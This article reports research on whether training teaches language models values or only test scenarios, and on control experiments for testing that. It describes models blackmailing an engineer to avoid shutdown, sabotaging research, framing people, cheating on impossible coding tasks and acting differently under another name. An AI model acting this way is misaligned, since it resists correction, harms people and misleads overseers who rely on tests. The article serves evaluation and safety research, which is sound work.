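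To test whether recognizing users helps the model, the developer can instead reverse every choice made by a random half of the users, which is equivalent to shuffling diagnoses by patient. A score clearly above 50% on the altered test labels means that recognizing users helps.

A model trained on shuffled preferences may not score 50% against the real test labels, because it can still be biased toward some kinds of answer. Wu found that a model trained with half of its labels swapped tended to rank answers by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. With all its labels random, the model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* scored 53.2% on RewardBench but 45.2% on RM-Bench; chance is 50% on both benchmarks. If people chose the longer answer in 60% of test pairs, a model that had learned nothing from the labels but happened to favour length could score 60%. The reward model trained on real preferences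 would then have to beat 60% to show that it had learned more than a preference for long answers.

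## Testing whether a language model learned a value or the test scenarios

Developers train language models to be honest, careful or fair, often using reward models, whose shortcuts a language model can pick up. A language model can do well in this training without acquiring the intended value. It may have learned only how to respond to the kinds of scenario in the training data, or how to talk about the value when asked.

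*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses psychologist Milton Rokeach's definition of values as standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. The paper tests for a value with scenarios that offer two actions, one that fits the value and one that fits a competing value. For example, someone who has spent years on a weak novel might ask whether to send it to publishers. An honest model would say it isn't ready, while one in the habit of pleasing users would praise it. On most requests the honest answer also pleases the user, so only conflicts like this can separate the two.

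In this section, a model has learned a value to the extent that its choices follow the value in situations unlike its training examples, including when other values or incentives favour a different choice. A model can recite a value, or behave well on tests that resemble its training data, without having learned the value in this sense.

### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took seriously unethical actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average misconduct rate of 22% across scenarios that invited blackmail, sabotage of research, or framing someone for a crime. The model's pretraining ended before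 Anthropic published the blackmail study, so it couldn't have memorized those scenarios.

The researchers first generated scenarios that closely resembled the test, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well in these scenarios. Misconduct fell only to 15%.

Training on better answers reduced misconduct much more. To generate these answers, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt (text that sets up a model's role before a conversation), such as to operate openly and leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instructions before training. The new answers tended to reason about ethics instead of simply ignoring the unethical option, and the best version cut misconduct to about 3%.

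| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, better-reasoned answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |

Training on test-like scenarios didn't carry over well to Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for many other kinds of misconduct. A developer who saw only the first four rows would miss this and think the problem was nearly solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic didn't train on them. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

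Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The scenarios stop working as a test, just as a test set does once developers have trained on it.

### Training on advice to users

The more interesting result is in the last row of the table, for the advice dataset, where the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, the person responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and says the decision belongs with the grid's operators and leadership.

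This dataset produced as much improvement as the larger set of test-like scenarios, though it was 28 times smaller. The model trained on it also had the best overall score on an older version of the automated assessment. The training data were ordinary conversations, while in the test the model acted on its own and used tools. Memorized responses to the test's temptations can't easily explain the improvement, because the training data contained no such temptations.

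The distance between training and test data makes the evidence stronger, but it doesn't explain why the training worked. To make the dataset, Claude drafted an answer to each user, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, close to the original 22%, so the conversations about dilemmas helped little by themselves. Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten answers taught ethical reasoning, though the experiment doesn't show which of their features mattered.

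Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested distant generalization with tighter controls in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with health conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of standard training on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and significantly worse on one. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can pass only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the reverse experiment, they left health and science out of the new training data, and scores on health tests still improved.

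Another control used the prompts from a version of the dataset that covered many subjects, but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits improved seven. The gains therefore depended on what the training rewarded, not just on practice with difficult situations.

### Memorizing the constitution

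Anthropic also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and academic papers, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. A model could learn to recite this material without acting on it. But after training on a large dataset of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The constitution doesn't mention the blackmail scenarios, and the researchers hadn't designed the stories to address them.

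Kutasov and colleagues give a second reason to think the models hadn't merely memorized the text. Experimental models that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and did better on the blackmail test. Memorization alone would have improved recall without changing behaviour. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and behaviour separately. Later, reinforcement learning improved factual recall but not the scores on open-ended questions, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why.

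The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This difference remained after further training on high-quality answers, and Anthropic found it in Opus 4.5 too. In a related test, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. So a model may have learned how a character called Claude behaves without fully behaving that way itself. Any test of a value should therefore vary the name and role the prompt gives the model.

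The document training was compared with a model that skipped it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of what the documents said from the effect of training on more text about AI and ethics. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a control that can separate the two. Researchers trained one copy of a model on about 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on as many documents about systems that misbehave, and a third on neither set. All three copies then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

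On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On seven tests in conversation, the copies trained on good behaviour and on misbehaviour scored similarly on five. The first did better on the blackmail test, and the second did better on a general test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the third copy on all seven. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. Without the copy trained on misbehaviour, the higher scores in conversation would have looked like a benefit of reading about good behaviour.

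This shows how much the choice of control matters, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's result, because the documents, models and later training were all different. OpenAI also warns that such documents might make a model better at recognizing tests without making it behave better elsewhere.

Anthropic ran most of its experiments on its mid-sized and small models, and the researchers note that other companies might get different results. Opus 4.5 had a misconduct rate of 0% on the test scenarios, but they say this doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. Even on the tested scenarios, the true rate may be above zero. If a model misbehaves in none of $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about $3/n$, so 500 clean runs would still be compatible with a rate of 0.6%. The researchers also acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take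 catastrophic action on its own, and that these methods don't replace good reinforcement learning.

### Different values from identical data

Training examples can fit several values equally well. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B. They fine-tuned both on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences as a commitment to affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as a liking for American things.

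After identical fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Both copies could have had the same training loss and the same score on new questions about cheese, so neither figure would have shown which value each copy had learned.

The researchers used the same method against the kind of misconduct Anthropic studied. They trained models on documents about a set of principles, then on simple conversations that followed those principles. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, and neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. Explaining the reasons for rules also helped. Qwen2.5-32B sometimes reinterpreted a bare list of rules to justify harmful actions. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate from 20% to 12%, while adding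 reasons instead reduced it to 2%.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trade routes, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter of seven rules. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about following the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. When they tested it on cases where the charter required a different crew, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They also found that a few contrary examples can undo this kind of steering.

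The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones in which the assistant chose the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet in conversation, both versions knew the rules, recited them and claimed to prefer rules to profit at about the same rates, so an interview would not have revealed the change.

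The two versions also differed when the crew required by the charter became more expensive. The model from the original fine-tuning kept following the charter as the price rose, while the version with 2% contrary examples followed it less and less.

In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Models learned those five almost perfectly, with or without training on documents about the charter. On the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air scored 53% after training on those documents and 19% after training on unrelated ones. If a test covered all seven rules equally, the model trained on the charter documents would score about 87%, and its developers might not notice that it broke two of the rules almost half the time.

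Baines and colleagues ran most settings only once, and assigning crews is much simpler than most moral choices. They also expect that AI companies have better methods than the public ones used in the experiment. Still, the experiment gives a clear case in which a model's choices did not match its stated values.

### Memorized questionnaires

Many researchers measure the values of language models with questionnaires written for people. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four of these questionnaires: the Big Five Inventory (personality), the Portrait Values Questionnaire (values), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and the Short Dark Triad (traits such as narcissism). It measured whether the models had memorized the items, could apply the scoring rules, and could pick answers that gave a chosen score.

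The models filled in a missing keyword correctly for 39% of items on average, and GPT-5 did so for 79%. The models also identified the trait or value that each item measures with an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.94 out of 1.

The researchers tested whether models could produce a chosen score by giving them each item with a target of the lowest, middle or highest score. On a five-point scale, random answers miss a target of 1 or 5 by an average of 2 points and a target of 3 by 1.2, which averages 1.73 across the three targets. The models missed by 0.45 on average, and GPT-5 by 0.10.

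Some of these results are weak evidence of memorization. Anyone who knows what extraversion means can tell that an item about being reserved measures it, and can choose answers that make them seem extraverted. When models tried to write out items given only the item numbers, their versions were on average no closer to the real wording than a short definition of the trait would be. The keyword test is better evidence, but Han and colleagues had no comparison model that was known never to have seen the questionnaires.

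People using a questionnaire have little reason to care whether a model memorized the items or understood them. If the model can produce almost any score on request, its score may reflect the answers it has learned to associate with a good assistant. The researchers didn't test whether models adjust their answers without being asked, so the results don't prove that published scores are wrong. But those scores are weak evidence of how a model will act, especially scores from the personality and values questionnaires, which showed the most contamination.

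### Training on one value shifts others

Liu and colleagues measured how training on one value changes a model's behaviour on others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting users' choices. For 49 of these values, they trained separate copies of four base models in two ways, on example answers and on preferences between answers. They then tested each copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two of the 66 values conflicted.

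For each value, they scored how far a model's choices followed it, from 0 to 1. If the score is $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, the shift is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 1 and counts as 0.25, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 loses a quarter of the starting score and counts as −0.25.

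Training Qwen3-8B on preferences shifted the trained value by 0.33 on average. The other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18, more than half as much. In the worst case, a value fell by 0.79. Each value conflicted with about 60 others across the scenarios, so direct conflicts with the trained value can account for only a small part of these shifts.

Similarity between the descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training a model on one would shift the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activations when it followed each value was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, but a perfect measure of this kind could reach 0.89. A developer therefore can't safely choose which other values to test by picking the ones that sound related.

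These shifts also affect how to interpret an improvement in the value a developer meant to train. If training on almost any value raises a model's honesty score, a higher score after honesty training is weak evidence that the model learned honesty. To check, a developer could adapt Liu and colleagues' method by training 19 other copies on different values, with the same amount of data, and comparing their honesty scores with that of the copy trained on honesty. If the honesty-trained copy ranks first of the 20, that is comparable to $p = 0.05$ in a shuffled-label control.

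### Designing a test for a value

A test of a value should hold out whole kinds of situation, as OpenAI did with health. It should also include some scenarios close to the training data, because a large drop from close to distant scenarios suggests that the model learned the scenarios rather than the value. The number of kinds matters more than the number of runs. If a model goes through three scenarios 333 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.1, the design-effect formula shows that the 999 runs provide about as much information as 29 independent ones.

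Developers should use new test items and keep them private. Rewording each item helps to show whether the model depends on particular phrases. Pairs of scenarios that look alike but call for opposite actions are also useful, because a model can't pass them by always refusing or always deferring to the user. Asking the model to act gives better evidence than asking it to rate itself.

Testing a model in another language is a demanding way to reword the scenarios. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, trained four models on preferences derived from 251,334 human moral judgments. The models quickly reached accuracies of about 69% to 78% on held-out examples, and they improved on two English-language tests of morality. But all four became less safe on a Chinese-language test of values and more likely to comply with disguised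 harmful requests.

Some scenarios should set the value against other values, and others should make following it require a sacrifice. Reporting the model's choices at several levels of sacrifice, as in the charter experiment, is more informative than reporting a single average. Before and after training, the developer should also score values that the training didn't target. Probes with proper controls can add evidence about what the model represents internally.

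The last part of the design is a control trained on mismatched value labels. The developer keeps the scenarios and amount of training the same but changes which answers count as following the value. This control is a proposal for training on example answers or preferences, but Li, Teng and colleagues ran a closely related one.

Researchers shuffled human judgments among actions to check a second training method, which changes a model's internal representations directly. With the real judgments, this method lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B by 11.45 points. With shuffled judgments, the rate still fell by 2.34 points. However, the researchers had chosen which saved version of each model to test by how well its representations matched the real judgments, so the control still used some real information. A developer can avoid this by fixing the number of training steps in advance.

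Several controls are useful together because each one tests a different explanation for a higher score:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Unrelated documents (Baines and colleagues) | More training of any kind raises the score |
| Documents about the opposite behaviour (OpenAI) | Reading about the topic is enough |
| Same prompts, rewards for general helpfulness (Jagadeesh and colleagues) | Practice on difficult situations is enough |
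| Shuffled judgments (Li, Teng and colleagues) | The labels don't need to match the value |

The developer shuffles labels by family, the set of scenarios that share a template, because scenarios within a family are not independent. Labels in the skin cancer data were shuffled by patient for the same reason. With 40 families in which honesty conflicts with loyalty, the developer flips a coin for each family to decide whether all its training examples show the honest choice or the loyal one. The developer trains the control on these examples, then measures how often it makes the choice the coin assigned in new scenarios from the same families. A score well above 50% would show that a model can pass this test by recognizing families, so only scenarios from new families can show whether it has learned honesty.
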